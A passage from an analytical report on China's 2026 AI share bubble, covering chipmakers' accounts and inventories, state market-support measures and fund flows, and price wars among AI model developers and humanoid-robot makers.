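| CXMT | 269 billion yuan, up 739% | 132 billion yuan | 466% | About 15% from first-day close to 30 October |

Cambricon is the strongest of the three accelerator companies, with profit of about 39% of sales. Government grants supplied only 123 million yuan, about 3% of its profit, according to *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026). Any state support therefore reached the company mainly through its sales.

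Moore Threads made a profit of 49 million yuan in the third quarter, after losing 41 million in the second. It had not expected to become profitable until 2027. But excluding one-off items, it lost 131 million yuan over the first nine months of the year, and its operations used 3.3 billion yuan of cash, 第一财经 reported. It had 5.4 billion yuan left at the end of September, enough for a little over a year at that rate.

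MetaX's profit is harder to interpret. Its forecast implies it earned at least 610 million yuan in the first half of the year, on revenue of about 1.3 billion. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that revenue jumped to 1.5 billion in the third quarter, but the forecast put profit between a loss of 25 million and a gain of 105 million. Chip sales alone probably don't explain the first-half profit.

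### How much the state buys

The size of state demand matters because sales to government-backed data centres could disappear if cities ran short of money. In results reported by 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026), Moore Threads lists internet companies, AI start-ups, telecoms operators, intelligent computing centres, research bodies and government among its customers, but does not break down its sales by customer type.

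A rough comparison leaves open how much of Chinese AI chipmakers' revenue comes from the state. Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX together sold about 15.6 billion yuan of products in nine months. The state invested 24.7 billion yuan in computing centres in 2024, according to Reuters' count of procurement documents. Even after allowing for the cost of buildings, purchases on that scale could account for a large part of the three companies' revenue. But Alibaba alone had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing, and private companies could easily have bought most of the chips.

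Even private orders for Chinese AI chips can depend on policy. An internet company that buys them because it can't get permission to import Nvidia's appears in the chipmaker's accounts as an ordinary commercial customer.

### First-day gains

Moore Threads and MetaX made enormous first-day gains when they listed in December 2025, about a month after the reported guidance on state-funded data centres. Guaranteed demand may not explain those gains, because companies in industries the guidance did not cover also rose sharply on their debuts. *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO* (Ma and Tao, 2026) reported that CXMT, which makes memory chips, closed its first day 466% above its offer price. Unitree, which makes robots, opened at more than seven times its offer price. Low offer prices, a small supply of shares and eager small investors could have produced such gains even without a purchasing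 rule.

The purchasing rules also don't explain the fall. Chinese chipmakers were still taking customers from Nvidia in the months before the crash, and their sales kept growing after it began. Cambricon's third-quarter profit was nearly two and a half times that of a year earlier, while its shares were losing more than a third of their value. *China AI Chip Stocks Slide Despite Surging Earnings* (Ge, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about whether spending on AI infrastructure would pay off.

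### Empty bubbles or overpriced businesses

One reason to doubt the strength of these companies is their unsold stock. At the end of September, Cambricon held inventory of 11.7 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the previous nine months. Moore Threads held 3.4 billion yuan, also slightly more than its nine-month revenue. These comparisons understate the amount of stock, because inventory is recorded at cost while revenue reflects selling prices. The products Moore Threads sold in those nine months had cost it about 1.5 billion yuan, so at the same average pace its inventory would last about 20 months. AI chips go out of date quickly, and some of this stock could end up nearly worthless.

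Another warning sign in Hygon's accounts is that advance payments from customers fell from 2 billion yuan at the start of the year to 12 million at the end of September, while inventory grew by 39%. Hygon may simply have delivered the prepaid orders, but customers had paid little in advance for new ones.

Protected demand can also disappear. If Beijing approved more Nvidia imports, or Washington allowed the sale of better chips, some customers would switch back.

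A more favourable explanation for the inventory is that companies are buying parts early. Manufacturing capacity and fast memory are scarce, and new export controls could cut off supplies, so a company that expects to grow has good reason to stock up. 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, likewise reads Cambricon's figures as a sign of heavy purchasing. Moore Threads had a gross margin above 50%, based on the gross profit in 财经网's *摩尔线程发布2026年三季报* (2026). Companies with too many chips and too few buyers usually have to cut prices, and a margin that high suggests Moore Threads had not yet had to.

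Cambricon is better described as a real but overpriced company than as an empty one. On 27 October, after most of the fall, the market still valued it at 574 billion yuan, nearly 140 times its profit over the previous 12 months. Investors were paying for rapid growth, and the company itself aims for at least 100 billion yuan of total revenue from 2026 to 2028. If sales in the last quarter of 2026 matched those of the third, revenue would have to more than double in 2027 and again in 2028 to meet that target. Revenue did more than double in the first nine months of 2026, but Cambricon would have to repeat that from a much higher base, while competing with Huawei and with limited factory capacity.

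Moore Threads and MetaX are harder to classify. Both have real products and fast-growing sales, but Moore Threads barely makes a profit and much of MetaX's profit is unexplained. Their value depends almost entirely on what they may earn years from now, so a buyer can justify a high price or a very low one depending on whether they believe in the protected market.

CXMT's shares look cheap by comparison. At 41.80 yuan a share on 30 October, the company was worth 2.84 trillion yuan, or about 14 to 16 times its expected 2026 profit, based on analysts' forecasts in *净赚544亿元！A股市值前三长鑫科技第三季度净利环比再增，董事会通过10亿至20亿元回购计划* (文, 2026). It also has a substantial business, and its operations brought in more cash than it reported in profit.

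CXMT's investors have more to fear from an ordinary fall in world memory prices than from a change of policy in Beijing, because 2026 may have been an exceptionally good year. The company lost 5.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. A year later, memory prices were so high that its products cost only about 10 yuan to make for every 100 yuan of sales. If prices fell by half and costs stayed the same, its gross profit would fall by about 56%. Profit growth had already slowed to 3% between the second and third quarters. Longsys, another Chinese memory company, said in October that DRAM prices were rising much more slowly (郑, 2026, *长鑫科技前三季度预计赚超1300亿元，董事长提议大笔回购*).

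## Stock-market policy and the rush of savers into AI shares

From September 2024 the Chinese government encouraged households to put more of their savings into shares, and AI companies became the most heavily traded part of the market. The official aim was a "slow bull", a market that rises steadily for years instead of soaring and crashing as Chinese shares had often done. Reuters, in an analysis carried by The Straits Times, described the policy as a way to get savers to fund the AI boom. Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market had become a "speculative crazy bull".

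### Why Beijing wanted savers in shares

Young technology companies often have little collateral for a bank loan, so selling shares suits them better. China's older listing rules were so rigid that many of these companies listed abroad. In 2018 Xi Jinping proposed a technology board in Shanghai, which began trading as the STAR Market on 22 July 2019 with 25 companies. By July 2026 the companies listed there were worth 15.5 trillion yuan, about a seventh of the whole Chinese market, according to Zhang (2026) in the South China Morning Post.

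A company receives money from the stock market only when it sells new shares. If one saver buys Cambricon shares from another, Cambricon gets nothing, although a high share price helps it raise money later. AI companies therefore received less from the rush into new listings than savers spent on the shares. When Unitree's shares began trading at more than seven times their offer price, about 86% of what buyers paid was profit for people who had bought at the offer price.

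The other reason was household wealth. Chinese families keep much of their savings in homes, which lost value in the property slump. A rising stock market could replace some of the loss and make people more willing to spend. This is a reasonable reading of the policy, though officials seldom say it so directly. Analysts quoted in Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) say the market matters for household assets and "property income", which probably means income from any asset, not just housing. Tian Yun, an economist in Beijing, told Liu (*China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'*, 2026) that a stable market was a way to support expectations, investment and consumption.

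### The measures since September 2024

The rally began in late September 2024, when the government promised economic stimulus. In October the People's Bank of China, the central bank, created two tools to support share prices, Xinhua reported. The first lets brokers, fund companies and insurers swap some of their assets for government bonds or similar securities, which they can easily borrow against to buy shares. Under the second, the central bank lends to commercial banks, which lend to listed companies and their main shareholders to buy the companies' shares.

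In January 2025, regulators also pressed the large state-owned insurers to aim to invest 30% of each year's new premiums in A-shares. Insurers hold their customers' money for many years, so in principle they can wait out a bad market when small investors cannot.

In June 2025 the China Securities Regulatory Commission created a separate tier on the STAR Market for unprofitable companies. It also let AI companies use a listing route that requires neither profit nor revenue. Easier listing increases the supply of shares, which by itself should hold prices down, but it also brings in companies with no profits to help buyers judge the share price. Moore Threads, which listed that December, did not expect to make a profit until 2027.

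Of the measures, direct buying by the "national team" was the one small investors could most easily take for a guarantee. The national team is the Chinese nickname for state-owned institutions that buy shares when the market falls. The most important is Central Huijin, a state investment company. It mostly buys exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold all the shares in an index and trade like a share.

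On 7 April 2025 the Shanghai Composite fell 7.34%, and more than 2,800 shares fell by the maximum allowed in a day. Central Huijin bought ETFs, and the next day it publicly described itself as the "national team", with a role like that of a stabilisation fund (public money used to steady prices). 第一财经 lists the officials who later repeated this description. In May 2025 the securities regulator's chairman, Wu Qing, said that Central Huijin took the lead with the central bank's backing, and called the arrangement one of the most effective in the world. He mentioned the role again at a Shanghai forum in June 2026, the month the STAR 50 peaked.

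### How official backing can raise a share price

Small investors may conclude that the government will not let a company fail when a state fund appears among its shareholders, as the Big Fund and several city funds did at the AI and chip companies. Chen Wensheng, the Hainan investor, reasoned roughly this way.

That conclusion assumes that the state will both keep the company in business with orders, loans and capital and support its share price. The state can do the first without doing the second. Cambricon's sales doubled in a market that government policy helped to protect, but its shares still lost more than a third of their value.

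When investors want to buy, how far a share price moves depends on how many shares are for sale. Founders and early investors usually cannot sell for some time after a listing, so trades in a small fraction of the shares can set the market value of the whole company, as they did on Unitree's first day. The state's stake can add to the scarcity, because a long-term public shareholder keeps its shares off the market.

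Index funds can then extend the rise when savers put new money into them, because the funds divide that money according to each company's market value. In an index of two companies, each worth 100 yuan, a saver's 30 yuan buys 15 yuan of each. If the AI company doubles in value, the next saver's 30 yuan buys 20 yuan of the AI company and 10 yuan of the other. Without new money, a fund that already holds every share in the index does not need to buy more of one that has risen, because its holding has risen in value too. But funds must buy a company when it grows large enough to join the index.

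The same rules also make index funds sell shares that have fallen. On 2 December 2026 FTSE Russell announced eight changes to its China A50 index of large mainland companies, to take effect after the close on 18 December. It removed the chip designers GigaDevice and Montage Technology and several makers of optical parts and circuit boards, and added three banks, two power companies and others. Funds that track the index must make the same trades. Nearly 60% of the money in Chinese-share ETFs worldwide follows FTSE China indexes. 曹 (2026), in *富时中国A50“换血”*, warns against reading the changes as a shift in foreign investors' taste, since the rules depend on the value of a company's tradable shares and how easily they trade.

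Belief in a state guarantee cannot alone explain the rush into AI shares. The state's backing is strongest for the big state-owned banks and similar companies, and Central Huijin's fund holdings are concentrated in broad indexes of large companies. If belief in state protection had been the main force, those shares should have risen too, but in the first half of 2026 the index of Shanghai's 50 biggest companies fell while the STAR 50 rose by 64%. Buyers must have wanted something that banks lacked, most obviously the prospect of very fast growth. State backing may have made them more willing to pay for that growth.

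### The market at its height

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI shares made up 42% of the value of A-shares and H-shares and 57% of turnover, the value of shares traded. Relative to their market value, AI shares therefore changed hands about 1.8 times as often as other shares. Fast trading suggests that many buyers meant to sell soon, and such buyers care more about what the next person will pay than about profits ten years away.

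The STAR 50's multiple of nearly 250 times trailing profits points the same way, but the later multiple of about 100 needs care. The 40% fall in prices accounts for only part of the drop, and profits would have had to rise by half to account for the rest:

250 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 100

The profits involved are small. The STAR 50 companies lost $480 billion in market value, or 40%, so they were worth about $1.2 trillion at the peak. At 250 times profits, their combined earnings were $4.8 billion a year. In late October they were worth $720 billion, which at 100 times profits implies earnings of $7.2 billion. A few chip companies could have earned the extra $2.4 billion, about 16 billion yuan, in a very good year.

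A change in the index's membership could have had the same effect, since one profitable newcomer would raise total profits. The newcomer cannot have been CXMT, which earned about 78 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. That is more than the whole index's profits implied by a multiple of 100, so including CXMT would have brought the multiple far below 100.

Reuters gave no date for the multiple's high of nearly 250. Trailing profits change only when companies publish their results, so the multiple may have peaked before the index did. If so, some of the profit growth came before the crash, and profits rose by less than half during it.

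*股票型ETF净申购近8000亿元！“国家队”加力发挥稳市作用* (昝, 2026) put the STAR 50's multiple even lower a month later, at 53 on 27 November, but it left out companies that were losing money, which makes a large difference. Suppose 40 profitable companies are worth 900 yuan and earn 18, while ten others are worth 100 and lose 9. The whole group trades at 111 times its profits, and the profitable companies alone at 50 times. The figure of 53 also came after further price falls and a new set of quarterly results. It is not evidence that AI shares had become half as expensive since October.

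### The state sold during the rally

Reuters reported that state investors sold shares during the rally to hold it back, which suggests that the government did not simply want prices as high as possible. Fund figures suggest that the sales were very large. Analysts at the broker China Securities picked 21 ETFs in which state investors had large holdings in mid-2025. These funds took in 671 billion yuan in October and November 2026, 凤凰网 reported, but net withdrawals for the year still stood at 794 billion yuan. Net withdrawals between January and September must therefore have been about 1.47 trillion yuan.

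Other investors also own these funds, and state institutions disclose their holdings only occasionally, so private investors probably did some of the selling. Still, the direction of the flows matches what people in the market told Reuters.

Regulators also restricted borrowing. In January 2026 the exchanges raised the minimum deposit for buying shares with money borrowed from a broker from 80% of the loan to 100%, according to 上交所's *沪深北交易所降低融资保证金比例下限至80%* (2026), a notice from the Shanghai exchange. The change reduced the most an investor with 1 million yuan could borrow from 1.25 million to 1 million. If the investor borrows the maximum, puts everything into shares and they fall by 40%, the loss is 800,000 yuan under the new rule, compared with 900,000 under the old one. The authorities also cracked down on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

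The STAR 50 still rose by 64% in the first half of 2026, with the tighter borrowing rule in force for most of that time. It might have risen further without the restrictions. State selling was also poorly targeted as a way to cool AI shares. Most of Central Huijin's money is in funds that follow broad indexes such as the CSI 300, so its sales weigh on banks and liquor makers as well as technology companies. These sales may have held back shares outside the bubble at least as much as those in it.

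Beijing's restraint weakens the charge that it set out to inflate AI shares. It is weaker evidence against the idea that investors expected official protection, because small investors could easily see a state fund among Unitree's owners but could hardly see Central Huijin withdrawing from an index fund.

Fund flows also show that some of the money came in after the peak. ETFs that follow a single industry or theme took in 31 billion yuan in June and 164 billion in July, when the STAR 50 lost nearly 26%. Many buyers evidently thought the fall had made shares cheap. In August and September, investors withdrew more from these funds than they put in. The funds cover coal and banks as well as AI, and insurers and private funds hold many of them, so the figures do not isolate small savers' purchases of AI shares.

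### Purchases that did not stop the fall

By the autumn the state was buying again. Nine of the main broad-index ETFs took in 676 billion yuan between 1 September and 26 November, according to 中金在线's *大资金逆向加仓力度不一般！宽基ETF净申购6760亿 超过924前力度* (2026). That was slightly more than they took in from January to 20 September 2024, just before the rally began, and the money came in three times as fast, at about 11.9 billion yuan a trading day.

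Some of the money went directly into the shares at the centre of the bubble. 昝 reports that STAR 50 ETFs took in more than 100 billion yuan from early October, and that investors bought more as prices fell. On 19 November one STAR 50 fund took in 9.9 billion yuan, more than any other share ETF that day, according to 中金在线's *ETF追踪丨11月19日股票型ETF净申购464亿元 资金加仓科创50ETF易方达* (2026).

昝 credits sudden waves of ETF trading with turning the main indexes upward on several days, but the trading did not change the trend. The CSI 300 entered a bear market in October, and the Shanghai Composite briefly fell below 3,500 points in November. The 676 billion yuan of purchases was large for a fund but only about 0.6% of the value of all Chinese shares.

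Xinhua says that mutual funds, brokers, private funds, the social security fund and insurers were all net buyers of shares from early October. If so, the net sellers were others, such as individuals, foreign investors and the companies' large shareholders. Reuters reported in late October that Asian funds had been selling Chinese shares for three months.

The government added new measures through November.

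| Date in 2026 | Measure | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 November | Third use of the central bank's swap tool | 100 billion yuan for one year; 31 brokers and fund companies bid |
| 4 November | Cheaper central bank loans for share buybacks | Rate cut from 1.25% to 1% |
| 6 November | State Council meeting | Called for better mechanisms to steady the market |
| 22 November | Easier borrowing to buy shares | Minimum deposit back to 80% from 30 November |
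| 27 November | Second State Council meeting | Greater role for the national team; ample funds for Central Huijin |

The buyback loans show that an announced sum can be much larger than the amount spent. The central bank also made the tool permanent, and banks applied for more than 200 billion yuan within two days, according to the People's Bank of China's notice. By the end of the month, nearly 100 companies had announced loans of up to 18.9 billion yuan in total. That was more than in the previous ten months combined, according to 中华网's *稳市的国家队都买了啥 重点增持ETF稳固市场* (2026), but less than a tenth of what the banks had applied for.

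According to *沪深北交易所降低融资保证金比例下限至80%* (刘, 2026), the change in the borrowing rule could in theory bring in nearly 400 billion yuan. That depends on investors wanting to borrow, and the Shanghai exchange said in its notice that borrowing to buy shares had recently dropped. The exchanges had restricted borrowing in January to restrain overeager investors, but ten months later they were encouraging it because investors had become too fearful. This is consistent with the aim of a slow bull market, but it encourages households to borrow more in a market that has just fallen a long way.

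### The meeting of 27 November

Premier Li Qiang chaired the State Council meeting on Friday 27 November. According to the official text, reprinted by 金融界, the State Council called on companies to pay higher dividends and buy back more shares, and on the national team to do more to steady the market. It also called on the authorities to provide Central Huijin with enough cash, and asked for policies to bring in more money from insurers, company pensions and the social security fund. Liu reports that no official account of such a meeting had used the term "national team" before. The central bank promised the same day to lend to Central Huijin if necessary.

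The government usually publishes these accounts after the market closes, but this time it did so around midday, just before the afternoon session. The Shenzhen Component, the main index of the Shenzhen exchange, ended the day 7.2% higher, and the STAR 50 gained 15.07%, 中华网 reported. More than 5,300 shares rose. Turnover reached 2.02 trillion yuan, 691 billion more than the day before.

The main change that day was the statement, as the state's purchases were not much larger than usual. The 21 ETFs that state investors favour took in 39 billion yuan, only about 2% of the day's turnover. They had taken in an average of about 29 billion on the nine previous trading days, when buying had failed to turn the market. Similarly, in 2024 index funds took in money for more than eight months with little effect, and shares soared only after the government promised stimulus.

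The pattern of gains also partly fits the idea that investors believed these shares had official backing. Xinhua reported that chip and electronics shares led the market, along with companies linked to the Big Fund, while banks lagged. But many of the leading shares had earlier lost around half their value, and shares that have fallen furthest often rebound most, whoever owns them.

On 4 December the Shenzhen Component fell 3% to 10,701.06 and nearly 5,100 shares declined, 漆 (2026) reported in *收盘｜上证指数跌1.24% 元件板块走低*. That left the index 1% below its close on the day of the surge but about 6% above its level the day before the surge. Innolight dropped 9%. InfoQuest, a Thai news agency, said that the lift from the government's measures was fading and that investors were cautious before the December meetings on economic policy. Morgan Stanley expected a quick recovery, according to *Peking greift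 durch* (2026), a German market report, which also said the national team had plenty of money left to spend. 中华网 puts Central Huijin's ETF holdings at about 1.05 trillion yuan.

### Did the rescue confirm a state guarantee?

Investors' response to the statement is good evidence that they care what the government promises. Tian Lihui of Nankai University told Yicai Global that the promise, once a temporary tool for crises, had become a permanent part of financial policy (*China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures*, 2026).

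It is much weaker evidence that buyers were right to feel safe in the spring. The government never named a price it would defend. Wei Fengchun, an economist at a fund company, told Yicai (第一财经) that official recognition of Central Huijin's role made it possible to set rules for who pays, what triggers a purchase, how large it is and how it ends. As of early December, the government had announced no such rules.

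Buyers did not know at what price the state would keep its promise to step in. If it acts only after a fall of more than 40%, the promise protects them only from losses beyond that point. That adds little to a share's value and comes nowhere near justifying a price of 250 times profits. Buyers who expected help after a fall of 10% could have justified paying more, but they were wrong about when it would come.

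The rescue in November cannot have persuaded anybody to buy in May. Only earlier signals could have done that, chiefly the purchases of April 2025 and the official statements that followed. Those signals concerned the whole market and included no promise that one fashionable group of shares would keep its value. Most of the money spent in the autumn of 2026 also went to the market as a whole.

The rescue may influence the next rally more than it contributed to this one, because investors have now seen the cabinet interrupt a trading day to support the market and technology shares gain the most. Investors who bought the STAR 50 at its June close were still down 38% on 1 December, but those who bought on 26 November made about 15% in a day.

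## Too many firms, price wars and weak profits

D'Silva's second argument was that state support brought too many similar companies into AI, and that they would have to cut prices until none of them earned much. This describes AI model developers and humanoid robot makers better than it describes the listed chipmakers, because customers wanted more Chinese chips than the factories could make.

The Chinese word for this kind of competition, in which rivals spend more and earn less, is *neijuan*, or involution. Leia Wang traces the term to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used it in 1963 for Javanese farming that absorbed ever more workers without raising output per head. The historian Philip Huang applied it to rural China in 1990. It entered everyday Chinese in 2020, after the anthropologist Xiang Biao described a contest that nobody can win or leave. Officials now use it for price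 wars and excess capacity.

### How crowding reduces profits

Developing an AI model costs about the same whether it attracts a thousand customers or a million. Suppose each developer spends 2 billion yuan a year on research, and the whole industry has 6 billion yuan of revenue left after paying to run the models. Two developers sharing that equally would get 3 billion each and make a profit of 1 billion, while six would get 1 billion each and lose 1 billion.

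If the six models are much alike, any developer can win customers by cutting its price, and it gains from each extra sale as long as the price is above the cost of running the model. The others have to follow, and the 6 billion shrinks. Running costs set a floor on prices. A model uses computing power and electricity for every token, while an app can serve its ten-millionth user for almost nothing, as Beijing Business Today explained in an article republished by 财经网.

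Normally the weakest companies run out of money and leave the market. A city that has given a company land, subsidies or capital has a reason to keep it open, which can prolong the price war. Even so, roughly 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, according to Chinese financiers cited by Wang.

### The Hundred Model War

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies released so many large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that the contest became known as the Hundred Model War. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 models, about 40% of the world's total, according to Wang. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance competed with start-ups such as Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and dozens of smaller companies offered nearly identical products. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

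Developers usually charge business customers by the token to use a model through an API, which connects it to the customer's software. The price war cut these prices by more than 90%. Customers on China's public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024, so average monthly usage was almost ten times higher. Ten times the usage at a tenth of the price brings in the same revenue, though the price and usage figures may not cover the same customers or months.

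Many of these developers soon ran into trouble. Wang reports that some accepted lower valuations, while others changed their business or closed. Any local support they had did not keep them all competing.

Prices rose in early 2026 and then fell again, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, and ByteDance released a much cheaper video model in June. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhou (2026) found price cuts of up to 99% over six months, but also found that some developers had begun to compete on performance instead. In August, DeepSeek introduced the higher peak-hour prices it had announced in June, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026).

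The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) explains that higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect developers' margins, while lower prices attract users and build market share.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax earn

Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and MiniMax are model developers listed in Hong Kong, so their accounts are public. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (2026), and comparisons of the two companies in Beijing Business Today and Huxiu.

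| First half of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan, up 400% | $117 million, up 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4%, down from 50.0% | 17.9%, up from 12.1% |
| Research and development | 2.1 billion yuan, up 34% | $297 million, up 139% |
| Net loss | 2.1 billion yuan, down 12% | $358 million, down 11% |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan, up 12% | $293 million, up 111% |

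Both companies could report a smaller loss even though their ordinary business was losing more. MiniMax's adjusted loss, which leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities, more than doubled.

Zhipu's gross margin fell mainly because it now earns most of its revenue from its API, rather than from installing models on customers' own machines. The API business's own gross margin rose from just below zero to 25%. MiniMax's gross margin was higher than a year earlier but well below the 33.7% of the previous six months, according to Huxiu.

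Zhipu and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research, so both would have lost money even if running their models had cost nothing. Low prices still matter, because at the same level of usage Zhipu would have needed to charge about 2.9 times as much to cover its running and research costs, and MiniMax about 3.4 times as much. Customers would have used less at those prices, so both companies would probably have needed to charge even more.

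These losses could not directly lower the STAR 50, which holds only mainland-listed shares. Investors also kept buying Zhipu despite the losses. On 1 September, two months into the crash, its shares traded at HK$1,230, more than ten times their January offer price.

### Why model prices fell

Prices fell partly because the technology improved. Zhipu told investors that its cost of producing a token had fallen 80% since the start of the year. It could have cut prices by as much without lowering its percentage margin, but it more than doubled its average API price. Analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) expected prices to keep falling because models were becoming more similar in ability and cheaper to run.

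Some prices, however, do not cover costs. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity used to generate the tokens. Electricity is only a small part of a data centre's cost, so a price that low would pay for very little of the chips.

Subsidies probably have little effect on the prices leading developers charge. Zhipu's running and research costs were about 2.8 billion yuan in six months, so even ten city voucher schemes paying it 10 million yuan a year each would cover less than 2% of its costs. Vouchers could matter much more to a small company. State investors' capital can help a developer survive its losses for longer, but nobody has shown that state money paid for the big price cuts.

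Free models, which the Financial Times stresses in the passage Schwartz quotes, also push prices down. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, any company with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it. The developer must then compete with cloud companies that did not pay for the research, and the price falls towards the cost of computing.

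Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model suggests that large cloud companies hurt developers by selling access to open models. Moonshot published all of the weights and let smaller organisations run the model themselves, but it limited large cloud companies' right to sell access to it, Xinhua reported.

Competition between large private companies pushes prices down too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can use the profits from their other businesses to win AI customers, which a start-up cannot do. In June Tencent's cloud business halved its price for using MiniMax's M3 model. Lee (2026), in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, reports that price competition has also made it harder for these large companies to earn money from AI. Alibaba's net profit fell by 75% in the second quarter of 2026, though its capital spending also rose sharply.

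American companies cut prices in the same months. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%, and that Anthropic dropped a planned increase. Liu attributes this to Chinese competition, while Xinhua describes Chinese developers as responding to OpenAI. Liu's account fits the dates better, since DeepSeek made its large cut in May. Either way, a developer without Chinese subsidies can cut prices just as steeply.

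Falling costs, free models and private rivalry therefore explain the price cuts better than subsidies do. The state probably contributed mainly by encouraging more companies to enter the market and helping some of them raise money.

### Humanoid robots

The state's influence on market entry is easier to see in robotics. Wang counted more than 150 manufacturers that had entered the market within two years of the industry ministry's November 2023 guidelines. Caixin Global (2026) counted more than 140 manufacturers in 2025, with over 330 products. Fortune (2025) reported that the planning commission was already warning of a bubble in November 2025.

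Most of these companies sell very little. Robot makers worldwide shipped just over 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026). AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, shipped more than 5,000 each. That left about 3,000 for everyone else, or an average of around 20 for each of the 140 Chinese companies even if foreign ones had shipped none.

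Prices are falling fastest for robots that are easy to make, such as entertainment models and machines with a humanlike upper body on a simpler base. Caixin Global reports fears that leading companies will cut prices to drive out rivals and then raise prices again. So far, the forecast falls are much smaller than those for AI models. The research firm GGII predicts that the price of a robot taller than 1.6 metres will fall 13%, from 268,000 yuan in 2026 to 234,000 in 2027, and that the price of a small one will fall 10% to 18,000 yuan.

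The larger problem is the gap between investment and sales. Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese makers of complete humanoid robots raised 81.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. GGII expected the whole Chinese market to be worth about 10 billion yuan that year. It also expected shipments of just over 50,000, down from the 60,000 forecast in January, because factories were slower to adopt the machines.

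Some of the demand comes from the state. On 9 June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state companies ordered local governments and state companies to test robots in factories, shops and hospitals. The target was about 10,000 humanoid robots in commercial use by the end of the year, equal to roughly a fifth of the shipments GGII expected.

The 17% fall in Unitree's profit that D'Silva mentions is weak evidence of a price war. The company's third-quarter revenue rose by 70%, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Research spending rose by about 91 million yuan while profit fell by about 23 million, so profit would have grown without the extra research. Unitree is also unusual in making a profit. Its founder said in November that most robotics companies were still losing money.

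### Electric cars and solar panels

Wang's most detailed precedent is electric cars. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, drawn by subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to local production licences. Subsidies began to shrink and competition grew in 2020, and roughly 400 of the companies closed. The survivors had learned to make cars cheaply. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, 38% more than Tesla, and its exports passed a million vehicles for the first time.

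But BYD was making cars long before 2015, so it was not one of those 500 ventures. Competition with them may have forced it to improve, and they may have helped build up its suppliers, but its success does not show that most of them were needed. The shake-out is also not over, and analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

Solar panels are a less encouraging precedent for investors. Chinese companies make most of the world's panels, yet Wang still lists solar power among the industries caught in involution, in which producers keep undercutting one another.

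Smaller AI-model developers have already been through a shake-out, but robot makers have barely begun theirs. GGII expects more than 15% of humanoid-robot companies to close or be bought within three years, which is mild compared with the loss of about 80% of the electric-car ventures. The forecast suggests that many weak robot makers will still be competing in 2029.

### Wang's case for overcapacity

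Wang argues that the apparent financial bubble is more likely a sign of industrial policy at work. State money enters a favoured industry faster than companies can use it well, and too many of them build the same thing. Most investors lose money, but the competition lowers prices, forces companies to improve their products quickly and creates a dense network of suppliers, so more people use the technology. When the home market is full, the surviving companies look for customers abroad.

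Wang accepts that the system wastes capital and is inefficient at producing returns for investors, so the argument does not show that AI shares were sensibly priced. A policy can spread a technology even if people who bought the shares at the peak lose much of their savings.

The growth in token use fits Wang's claim about adoption. But it does not show how much overcapacity contributed to that growth, because better technology and free models would have lowered prices even with fewer companies.

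The evidence on exports is mixed. In February 2026 Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. The next month, Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But a foreign customer who downloads a free model may pay its developer nothing, whereas BYD earns money from every car it exports. If cheap state capital helped pay for the model, some of the benefit goes to foreigners at Chinese taxpayers' expense.

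MiniMax made $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, which was 60.8% of its revenue and more than three times as much as a year earlier. Its mainland revenue grew even faster, to more than five times its earlier level, according to 卜's figures. This suggests that a saturated home market isn't what is pushing the company abroad, because foreign sales should then have grown faster than domestic ones.

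Chinese companies in other industries have expanded abroad as Wang describes. Rhodium Group (2026) found that they were increasing their dominance of world trade and that foreign countries were becoming more dependent on Chinese supply chains. For AI, such expansion is still mostly a forecast. The evidence for it would be better if several Chinese developers earned enough abroad to pay for their research.

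### What industrial policy costs

The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, argues that China's industrial policy produces far more losers than winners and that even the success of its electric cars is doubtful. But one very large winner can pay for many failures, so what the economy gave up to produce the winners is a better test than the number of losers.

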